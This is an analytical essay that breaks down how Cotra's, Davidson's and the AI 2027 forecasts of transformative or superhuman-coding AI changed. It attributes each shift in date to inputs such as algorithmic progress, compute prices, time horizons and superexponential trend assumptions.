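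This is a structural change, and Cotra published no new growth rate with it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the feedback in Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043, which is one indication of how large the effect could be. That shift is as large as Cotra's whole revision, but she also had other reasons for revising, so the feedback could account for all ten years only if those reasons cancelled each other out.

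Fifth, deep learning kept improving with scale between 2020 and 2022. In 2020 Cotra had given an 80% chance that scaling up existing techniques would produce a transformative model with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. That figure equals the combined weight of all her anchors except evolution. She became modestly more confident because progress could have stalled and didn't.

The sixth reason was that AI systems had done better on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted. Cotra was unsure how much weight to give this and thought she might be giving it too little. Her model made no clear predictions about near-term progress because it compared AI systems to brains. For example, she asked how good a mouse would be at coding if it had evolved to write code.

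Finally, Cotra revised her starting price for computing. The 2020 report assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. She now thought the true figure was about 9.4 times higher, after corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. She kept her forecast that FLOP per dollar would double about every 2.5 years. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the actual price of computing soon fell outside the 90% confidence interval of the forecasters in the existential-risk tournament, and Cotra's original forecast was bound to end up closer than theirs.

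None of the seven reasons was a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later turned out to have the largest error.

### Reasons for later dates

Cotra thought her reasons for later dates were much weaker. One was that companies had been slow to turn language models into products. She had expected personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex seemed to. Either the models were less impressive than she had thought, or making money from a capable model was harder. A reader suggested a third explanation, that large companies were holding models back for fear of a scandal.

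Another reason came from research on how much data a model needs. Cotra's report, following work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, assumed that data should grow as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla result, named after the language model they trained, which implied that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters. Cotra's brain-sized network has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, so it needs about 380 times as much data as GPT-3 under the old rule and about 1,700 times as much under the new one, a 4.4-fold increase. The total is higher still if GPT-3 itself should have been trained on more data.

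Cotra's method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs. A better way to train models can therefore push the forecast for TAI later, if it calls for more data and so more computation. One reader pointed out that this seems odd. Developers could still use the old recipe, so a discovery that makes training more efficient should only help them. If Cotra had instead fixed a level of performance and looked for the way to reach it with the least computation, the same result would have brought the date forward.

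That explains why the date moved later, but the reader also doubted that the network's size should be fixed. People can't extend their lives to gather more data, so evolution may have produced larger brains than a developer with plenty of data would need. A smaller network trained on more data might then do the same work. But developers might not have enough data. A reader compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of publicly available text with the 22 trillion data points that the median transformative model in Cotra's report would need.

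### How many years the reasons account for

Cotra never said how many of the ten years each of her reasons accounted for. The estimates below are calculated here from her inputs, and they depend on how fast effective compute grows. Astral Codex Ten reports that she and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. Her rates for the years after 2025, as summarized by Epoch AI, imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how far each change would move the date if it applied to every scenario.

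| Change | Size in OOM | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar 9.4 times higher | 0.97 | 1.7 earlier | 2.5 earlier |
| H from 32 seconds to 1 second | 1.5 | 2.7 earlier | 3.8 earlier |
| H from 9 hours to 32 seconds | 3.0 | 5.4 earlier | 7.7 earlier |
| Model one tenth the size | 1.8 | 3.2 earlier | 4.6 earlier |
| Data in proportion to parameters | 0.65 | 1.2 later | 1.7 later |

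Nine hours is the middle of the medium-horizon range on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gave no new model size, so the tenfold cut is only an illustration. It saves 1.8 orders of magnitude because the model performs a tenth of the computation per subjective second and needs about a sixth of the data.

The correction to computing prices is the easiest to estimate, because it raises effective compute by the same factor in every scenario and every year. It probably moved the median more than 1.7 years earlier, because the size of the shift depends on how fast effective compute is growing around the median date, and in the 2020 model that growth has slowed by then. If spending on a training run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches Cotra's cap, 1% of a $40 trillion economy, in about 2042. After that, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold a year, almost entirely from cheaper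 computation and better algorithms. At that rate, the correction moves the median about four years earlier.

At the same growth rates, effective compute in the 2020 model grows by about 2.7 OOM between 2040 and 2050, so moving the median from 2050 to 2040 takes a total change of about that size. Moving the 15% date from 2036 to 2030 takes 2.3 OOM, and moving the 60% date from 2064 to 2050 takes 3.4 OOM. A single adjustment of about three OOM, including about one from the price correction, would therefore reproduce most of Cotra's revision, including the larger shifts at later dates.

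That is a lot for the last reason on her list. If each of the other six were worth at least as much, all seven would add up to about seven OOM or more, though several of them overlap and her reasons for later dates offset some of the total. The list also can't be strictly ranked by how many years each reason moved the median. Cotra called the effect of continued scaling modest but listed it above the price correction. If continued scaling raised her 80% chance that scaling would work to 85%, all her probabilities would rise by a sixteenth and the median would move just over a year earlier.

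Cotra's forecast is a mixture of anchors, so changing the horizon for one anchor does not necessarily move the overall median. In 2020 the short-horizon anchor had a weight of 20%, and its compute requirement was already well below the overall median of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Lowering its H from 32 seconds to 1 second brings that anchor's date forward by 2.7 years but barely changes the overall median. To move the median, Cotra had to take weight away from the longer horizons.

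If Cotra moved all 15 percentage points of the long-horizon anchor to GPT-N, the halfway point would fall to about 10³³ FLOP, near the bottom of the medium-horizon range and 1.5 orders of magnitude lower than before. Together with the price correction, the reduction would be 2.5 orders of magnitude, enough to account for most of the ten years. Cotra didn't publish new weights, so this shows only that a moderate change would have been enough.

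Astral Codex Ten argues that the horizon anchors made little difference, since the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the middle one barely changes the result. This is true of the 2020 weights, which were spread fairly evenly around the middle. But shifting weight from long horizons to short ones can still matter, because going from nine hours to one second lowers the requirement by 4.5 orders of magnitude, out of the roughly 12 that the blog says AI had to cross.

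Cotra's first three reasons should have a single combined share. All of them shorten H, so adding up their separate effects would count the same reduction more than once. They also depend on each other. Meta-learning is unnecessary only if the first transformative models can do their work without learning new skills efficiently. Cotra believed they could because she had lowered the bar for a transformative model to doing AI research. With the old bar, she would have had little reason to drop meta-learning or to give GPT-N much weight, so combining the old bar with the new horizons would not describe anything she believed.

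The effects of the remaining reasons are harder to calculate. Feedback from investment changes the growth rate, so its effect depends on the size of the gap, and Cotra gave no new rate. Benchmark results and slow sales aren't inputs to her model, but they could have changed her beliefs about the requirement, the growth rate or both.

### The steep drop after 2040

One reader calculated how fast the new probabilities rise each year. They go from 35% by 2036 to 50% by 2040, or 3.75 percentage points a year, but then reach only 60% by 2050, or 1 point a year. Someone who held these views and reached 2040 without TAI would give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years, much lower than the reader's own estimate would have been.

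Cotra replied that the numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but that such a drop isn't necessarily a mistake. Spending on large training runs was rising quickly from a low base, and every large increase in resources brings another chance of reaching TAI. If that hasn't happened by the 2040s or 2050s, companies will already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and will find it hard to keep increasing the amount so fast, so the yearly probability should fall. The reader agreed that spending growth would slow eventually but answered that nobody can be confident it will do so right around 2040. Averaging over many possible dates for the slowdown gives a smoother decline.

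If Cotra had kept her 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 and spread the difference evenly over the years between, her median would have been about 2044. Up to four of the ten years of her revision thus depend on how she smoothed the curve between those two points. The reader's argument doesn't require a straight line, so the true correction would be smaller than four years, but still comparable to the effect of the price error.

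Other readers noticed a near-term dip in the probability added each year. A 10% chance by 2026 and 15% by 2030 means 2.5 percentage points a year until 2026, then 1.25 a year until 2030. The rate then rises to more than 3 points a year from 2030 to 2036. Moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028 would remove the dip without affecting the median.

### Her forecasts since 2022

Cotra's later dates are for narrower milestones than TAI, so subtracting them from 2040 would exaggerate how far she has moved. In an exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, she wrote that her timelines were about a year later than his at the 25th percentile and one or two years later at the median, which implied a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model's probabilities for those years were about 5% and 9% to 11%, so hers had risen roughly fivefold.

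The comparison is inexact in two ways. The milestone in the exchange was easier than TAI (it would arrive about two years sooner, according to one participant), which makes the increase look too large. The 2020 model estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model, not when one would exist. Allowing for the time to build it would lower the 2020 probabilities and make the increase larger.

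Cotra's probabilities for the end of 2026 were 10% for near-full automation of AI research and development, 5% for TED-AI and 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself without people. The 10% is about the same as the probability she gave in 2022 for TAI by 2026, when her bar for TAI was the automation of most ML research. Her near-term probability had barely changed, although her median date was now years earlier. She also raised her expectations for AI agents, and came to expect them to handle 100-hour tasks by the end of 2026, according to daily.dev's *Import AI 448*, a digest of a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic.

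In 2026 she also replaced the single milestone of TAI with six. She defined three levels of automation, called adequacy, parity and supremacy, and applied them to both AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI needs. At supremacy, human workers contribute too little to justify the effort of working with them. She thought AI research was already very close to adequacy, the lowest level.

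*AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* puts Cotra's date for parity in AI research in early 2030. It is a second-hand summary of Greenblatt's Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Parity here means a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. The summary puts Greenblatt's own median for a similar milestone in early 2031. If both dates are right, Cotra's date had moved from a year or two later than Greenblatt's to about a year earlier.

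Cotra made her November 2026 statements after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By "naively", she meant that this was where an extrapolation leads, not her median. She also called for far more and better evidence, since Anthropic had redacted important parts of the report.

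Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's firmer judgement that AI research at Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in the company's safety policy. She based this on the policy and her colleagues' report. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. In 2022 Cotra had set the bar for TAI at AI that speeds up AI progress manyfold.

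## Davidson's takeoff model rerun with measured growth rates

Davidson (*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, 2023) asked how long AI would take to go from doing a fifth of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Cotra's 2020 model could not be used to estimate this because it left out any effect of AI on research until someone trains a transformative model. Davidson kept her method of setting the compute requirement (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, 2025), but in his model weaker AI systems help develop stronger ones.

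Davidson's milestone is AI that could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, also called full economic automation. Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means companies would find it profitable to adapt their tools and workflows to the AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone now doing the work, though companies need not have replaced anyone yet. He considered this a higher bar than TAI.

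### Automating the easiest tasks first

The model ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train AI that can do them. Davidson's best guess, assuming 2020 algorithms, was 10³⁶ FLOP for all cognitive tasks and 10³² for the easiest 20%. He called this difference of four orders of magnitude (OOM) the effective FLOP gap, and thought anything from one to eight OOM was plausible. The relation between brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of about two OOM, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about five.

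A formula in the program fills in the rest of the curve. With Davidson's best guesses, automation starts at 10³⁰ FLOP and reaches 5% at about 4 × 10³⁰, 20% at 10³², 50% at about 5 × 10³³ and 100% at 10³⁶.

At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up the share of tasks that AI can do. AI takes over those tasks, including the ones in hardware and software research, and people move to the tasks that remain. Research speeds up, so the next training run has better chips and algorithms. Economic output also grows, which leaves more money for training. When AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending starts to grow faster.

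In a post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. These gains compound. In his best-guess run, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years if only human investment grows and about 5 years if AI also helps.

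For a fixed requirement, a wider gap therefore brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping earlier. But a critic who read the code found that the formula also has a less sensible effect. Suppose a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widens the gap to seven OOM, which keeps the 20% level at 10³². The formula then lowers the requirement for every level below 20%, so investors in the model wake up to AI's potential about 2.5 years earlier, even though the user changed only their belief about the hardest tasks.

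### Why some people quote 2043 and others 2040

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations, using Cotra's distribution for the requirement with small adjustments for the harder milestone. The median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for her model. He attributed the ten-year shift to three main causes, including help from AI before full automation, which he estimated accounted for about six years, and faster growth in training budgets, which accounted for about two. Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the shift to AI speeding up its own development.

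The third cause, which accounted for about five years of the change, was a trade-off between training and running a model. AI often does better if it thinks for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson calculated that a company able to train AI on 10³⁶ FLOP could run about 10 trillion copies of it. The company could instead train a smaller model sooner and use the surplus computation to let it think for longer.

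The three effects add up to 13 years rather than ten because Davidson's model also includes some changes that make dates later, and because he didn't measure all the effects on the median of the simulations. The feedback from automation to research accounts for roughly half of the 13 years. The ten-year shift understates the total effect of his changes because his milestone is harder to reach than Cotra's.

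The other date, 2040, comes from the public interactive version of the model, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents separately from the simulations. For a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson's best-guess run gives 2044 without the trade-off between training and running, and around 2039 with it. Most likely, then, 2040 is the result of a single best-guess run that includes the trade-off, and 2043 is the median of the simulations. Measuring from Cotra's 2053 to 2040 instead of 2043 would therefore overstate the structural change by three years.

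### The two changes in the rerun

In 2025 John Crox reran the interactive model, which had originally given a date of 2040. He first updated its growth rates using Epoch AI data, which showed training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. Combined, these rates meant effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, up from about 2.5-fold in the original settings.

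Davidson's program has no single setting for growth, so Crox had to change several.

| Input | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the share of chips used for training | 55% | 150% |
| The same after investors wake up | 110% | 150% |
| Yearly growth in the share of resources used for hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in labour and computation for software research | 18% | 140% |
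| FLOP required for full automation | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³² |

He kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Research inputs therefore had to grow 2.4-fold a year to produce the measured threefold yearly gain in efficiency, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

The last row is Crox's second main change, which depends much more on judgement than the first. It estimates the compute needed for full automation from what current AI can do, instead of from a comparison with the brain. Crox estimated that AI systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. He put the largest of these systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's curve spans about six OOM from the first automated tasks to the last, so Crox placed full automation at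 about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5.3 OOM above the largest late-2024 systems.

The observation is Crox's estimate from two sources, neither of which gives a percentage of tasks. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers working for four hours, although people gained more from extra time. Crox also cited interviews in which AI researchers said they expected early automation to come mainly from software engineering. As a check, he considered whether researchers would pay around $500 a month for AI help with their core work, and thought they probably would.

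If each doubling of the automated share takes the same amount of effective compute, going from 1% to 10% covers half of the six OOM. Crox's range for current automation therefore leaves three OOM of uncertainty in the requirement, or nearly three years at 12-fold annual growth. He also used a measurement of automation in AI research to set the requirement for the whole economy. Davidson expected research tasks to be easier to automate, so AI that can do 2.5% of them can probably do less than 2.5% of all cognitive work. That would put full automation further away than Crox calculated.

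Davidson had also used current AI abilities to constrain his model, but his constraint ruled out early dates. He discarded simulations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development.

### How much each change moved the date

Crox published enough results to calculate how much each update contributes, whichever is applied first. Updating only the growth rates moves the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034, about 6 years earlier. Updating only the requirement moves it to 2032, 8 years earlier. Updating both moves it to late 2028, about 12 years earlier, which is about 2 years less than the sum of the separate shifts.

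| Order | Faster growth | Lower requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Requirement first | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Shapley average | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Crox attributed about half of the change to growth, which is right if the growth rates are updated first, but their share falls to a third if they are updated second. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone bring the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the estimate of what AI could already automate.

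The median date in Davidson's own simulations is also sensitive to the compute requirement. When he lowered the requirement's median from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP and changed nothing else, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. That nine-year shift is about as large as the whole shift from Cotra's model to his.

Crox's headline date of 2030 is a mean, close to the average of three scenarios he built by hand. It is not the result of the run with both updates.

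| Scenario | Research tasks automated in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 OOM | No slowdown | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 OOM | Training computation slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year by about 2030, and algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 2.25-fold by the early 2030s | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 OOM | Training computation slows to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s; algorithms improve 1.5-fold throughout | 2035 to 2036 |

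In the central scenario, AI can automate 10% of AI research by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and everything by the end of 2028. Crox called the scenarios speculative and gave them no probabilities, so his 2030 is not a median like Davidson's 2043. The gap between the two dates reflects that difference as well as the changed inputs.

The scenarios also leave out most of the feedback that Davidson added, in which AI speeds up AI research. Crox calculated them in a spreadsheet where this speedup doesn't begin until about a year before full automation. He estimated that it brings the central date forward by only one or two years, whereas Davidson estimated about six. When effective compute is already growing 12-fold a year, full automation is close even without the feedback, so the feedback can't bring it forward by as much.

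Narrowing the gap also has opposite effects in the spreadsheet and in Davidson's program. The program keeps the requirement fixed, so a narrower gap means less help from AI and a later date. Crox calculated the requirement by adding the gap to the level of current systems, so a narrower gap lowers the requirement and gives an earlier date. Entering Crox's aggressive gap of 4.5 OOM in the interactive model without changing the requirement would therefore make the date later.

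### Algorithmic progress and the growth error

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective used the rerun to explain why Cotra's and Davidson's dates had been too late. Both forecasters' estimates of spending and computing prices were close to the actual figures. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated it at 200%.

Total growth was expected to be 3.6-fold a year but was actually 10.7-fold, so the forecast was too low by log₁₀ 10.7 − log₁₀ 3.6, or 0.47 orders of magnitude a year. For algorithmic progress, it was too low by log₁₀ 3.0 − log₁₀ 1.3, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year.

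| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Measured | Shortfall in OOM a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 23% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 77% |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.47 | 100% |

The assumed 2.8 comes from dividing the old estimate for all of effective compute, 3.6, by 1.3. The measured growth of computation alone is also 3.6, by coincidence.

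Algorithmic progress also accounts for about three quarters of the change when it is measured in years. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, 12 OOM separated the AI of 2020 from human-level AI. Crossing that gap takes about 21.6 years at the assumed rate and 11.7 at the measured one. Correcting only algorithmic progress reduces the time to 13.1 years. Averaged over the two possible orders of making the corrections, algorithmic progress accounts for 7.4 of the 9.9 years saved. This calculation leaves out the feedback from automation, which would shorten all of these times.

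Crox's figures, 2.5-fold against 12-fold, make the original look worse than the other comparison does, though the measured rates are nearly the same in both. Both put algorithmic progress at threefold a year, and they differ only on the yearly growth of training computation, which is 3.6-fold in one and about fourfold in the other. Epoch AI's own figures for this growth are not quite consistent. Crox noted that spending growth of 2.6-fold and a 35% yearly improvement in computation per dollar multiply to about 3.5-fold, while Epoch AI's direct estimate for training computation was 4.6-fold.

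The assumed rates differ more, because growth in Davidson's model changes over time. The 2.5-fold rate comes from the interactive model's settings before investors wake up. In a simpler calculation by Davidson, effective compute grows about fivefold a year just after that point, then 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. A rate of 3.6-fold falls between the two, so it is a reasonable single summary but not a reasonable rate for any particular year.

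Algorithmic progress makes up three quarters of the shortfall in the retrospective's comparison, but only a little over half with the interactive model's original settings. Those settings imply that algorithms improve about 1.2-fold a year, and training computation also grows more slowly than in the retrospective's comparison. Crox described actual progress as about five times faster than the model assumed, which is the ratio of the annual growth factors, 12 and 2.5. But the wait depends on growth in orders of magnitude a year, and by that measure the actual rate is only 2.7 times as fast.

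### Why the original estimate was low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, on the ImageNet test. The newest needed about 44 times less than AlexNet. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

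Cotra compared this with two other sources. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to a colleague who knew it. Cotra didn't examine the study in detail, partly because most of it predated deep learning.

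She then assumed slower progress than the ImageNet study had found, with a halving time of 2 to 3 years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but can't do that for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with the size of this adjustment and some to adjust in the other direction.

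Cotra's adjustment explains less than a third of the error. It lowered the rate from 0.23 to 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, while Epoch AI's later estimate is 0.48. Even if she had used the ImageNet result unchanged, her estimate would have been 0.25 OOM a year too low. Astral Codex Ten argues that the ImageNet result was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and there was much more room to improve at the frontier.

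Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that algorithmic efficiency for AGI would double every 2.5 years, so the agreement between the two models was not independent evidence. He called this assumption conservative, knowing that most measurements gave a doubling time of one to two years. He also knew of a newer Epoch AI analysis that put the doubling time on ImageNet at 10 months, and he suspected that language models were improving faster still. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

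### How fast algorithms improve now

The threefold rate that replaced Cotra's estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI calculated it from the performance of language and vision models over time, using few data points and a mixture of tests, and couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Some critics think the method doesn't distinguish making existing models cheaper from improving new, larger ones, so Crox used a 1.5-fold rate in his conservative scenario. He also thought the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1 and o3 might have raised the rate to tenfold a year or more.

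| Estimate or assumption | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Davidson's assumption | 2.5 years | 1.3 |
| Grace's six fields | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Hernandez and Brown, ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, ImageNet | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | 7.6 months | 3.0 |
| Crox, conservative scenario | 20 months | 1.5 |
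| Crox, possible rate for reasoning models | 3.6 months | 10 |

Progress is hard to measure partly because one number may not describe it at every scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, does better than older designs in large models but worse in small ones. An estimate that includes small models can therefore understate the transformer's contribution at the frontier. Other improvements, such as careful tuning of a training run's settings, often work for one family of models but don't carry over to the next. Counting those as lasting progress would make the estimate too high.

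The disagreement over algorithmic progress changes the result by several years. If training computation grows fourfold a year, closing the 5.3 OOM gap between the systems of late 2024 and Crox's requirement takes 6.8 years with 1.5-fold annual algorithmic progress, 4.9 years with threefold progress and 3.3 years with tenfold progress, assuming no slowdown and no help from AI. With Davidson's original requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, which is nine OOM away, the same three rates give 11.6, 8.3 and 5.6 years.

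## The AI 2027 timelines model and its corrections in 2025

The model published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 starts from the length of task that AI can already complete, whereas Cotra and Davidson both started from the computation a milestone requires. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the model in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when a leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder (SC). An SC does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the SC for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

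The model has two variants, called time horizon extension and benchmarks-and-gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic each entered their own estimates, as did professional forecasters from FutureSearch. All of them assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no major disruption to supply chains.

| Median date for an SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
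| Benchmarks-and-gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters put their all-things-considered date for a superhuman coder (SC) about a year later than their model's, mainly because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not make an SC their top priority. The AI 2027 scenario has an SC in March 2027, earlier than any of Lifland's medians.

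### The two variants

Time horizon extension is the simpler variant. It starts at 15 minutes, the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9. They added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. The simulation also includes AI speeding up research.

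The forecasters disagreed widely about the required horizon. Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but he raised this to 10 years for METR's tasks, which have clearer feedback than real work. METR also timed people who were less skilled than the best engineers and didn't know the code, which makes the measured horizons longer. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

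Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take 73 months and end in 2031. Lifland's median of August 2027 was almost four years earlier, so it depended heavily on the assumptions that speed up the trend.

Benchmarks-and-gaps starts from a forecast of when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average in eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to get from a system that saturates RE-Bench to a superhuman coder (SC).

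| Gap after RE-Bench, median months | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
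| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, since medians don't add up exactly, but they explain much of the disagreement. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for RE-Bench saturation, yet their final medians were about four years apart. That gap is larger than the effect of any correction to the model in 2025.

Lifland put more weight on this variant because it estimates each gap between METR's tasks and real work separately, whereas time horizon extension uses a single number, the required horizon, to cover them all. But most of the gap estimates are guesses about systems that don't exist yet.

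### Why superexponential growth leads to a finite date

Both variants can follow three kinds of trend. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth, and Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the version first posted in April, justified this by suggesting that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less AI progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, because reasoning over long periods generalizes easily.

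The series below starts from 15 minutes and leaves out any help from AI in research.

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling | Time horizon reached | Total time | Total at a constant 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 30 minutes | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 4.05 months | 1 hour | 8.6 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 3.6 months | 2 hours | 12.2 months | 13.5 months |
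| 5 | 3.0 months | 8 hours | 18.4 months | 22.5 months |
| 10 | 1.7 months | 256 hours | 29.3 months | 45 months |
| 20 | 0.6 months | 131 working years | 39.5 months | 90 months |
| 30 | 0.2 months | 134,000 working years | 43.1 months | 135 months |

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

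When r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the total time cannot exceed T ÷ (1 − r). With T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, this limit is 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the curve therefore passes every finite time horizon by December 2028. The limit does not depend on the starting horizon or the required one.

The required horizon therefore matters much less on this curve. Lifland's 10 years is about 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months, a difference that adds 28 months to the wait with exponential growth but less than eight with superexponential growth. T and r matter most. If each doubling took 7% less time than the last instead of 10%, the limit would be 64 months instead of 45.

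### What titotal's critique found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, most of it written before Lifland's first corrections appeared. One of its main objections was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for an SC was still in mid-2026.

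The median in that test did move, to 2035. Superexponential runs made up less than half of the simulation, so the median also depended on the slower runs, which are very sensitive to the starting horizon. If nearly all of Lifland's superexponential runs finish first, they supply 45% of the probability, and the median falls among the fastest ninth of the exponential runs. A reader of the critique noticed that greater uncertainty about exponential growth can therefore move the median earlier, because it makes the fastest exponential runs even faster.

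In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) accepted the calculation but objected to changing the starting horizon by itself. They tie the speed of each doubling to how capable AI is, so a lower start should also mean a slower first doubling. If AI had started at 7.5 minutes, for example, the first doubling should have taken 5 months, after which the curve would continue as before. The limit would then be 50 months instead of 45. This answers the nanosecond example, but it means users can't safely change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time.

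Lifland and Jurkovic also fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores. The curve predicted saturation in 2026, but the simulation did not use it directly. Instead, it drew the saturation date from ranges they had set by judgement. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The write-up listed these ranges (titotal at first said it didn't, then retracted the claim), but Lifland agreed that it should have explained the adjustment from the curve more clearly. He also thought it plausible that the model would be better without RE-Bench.

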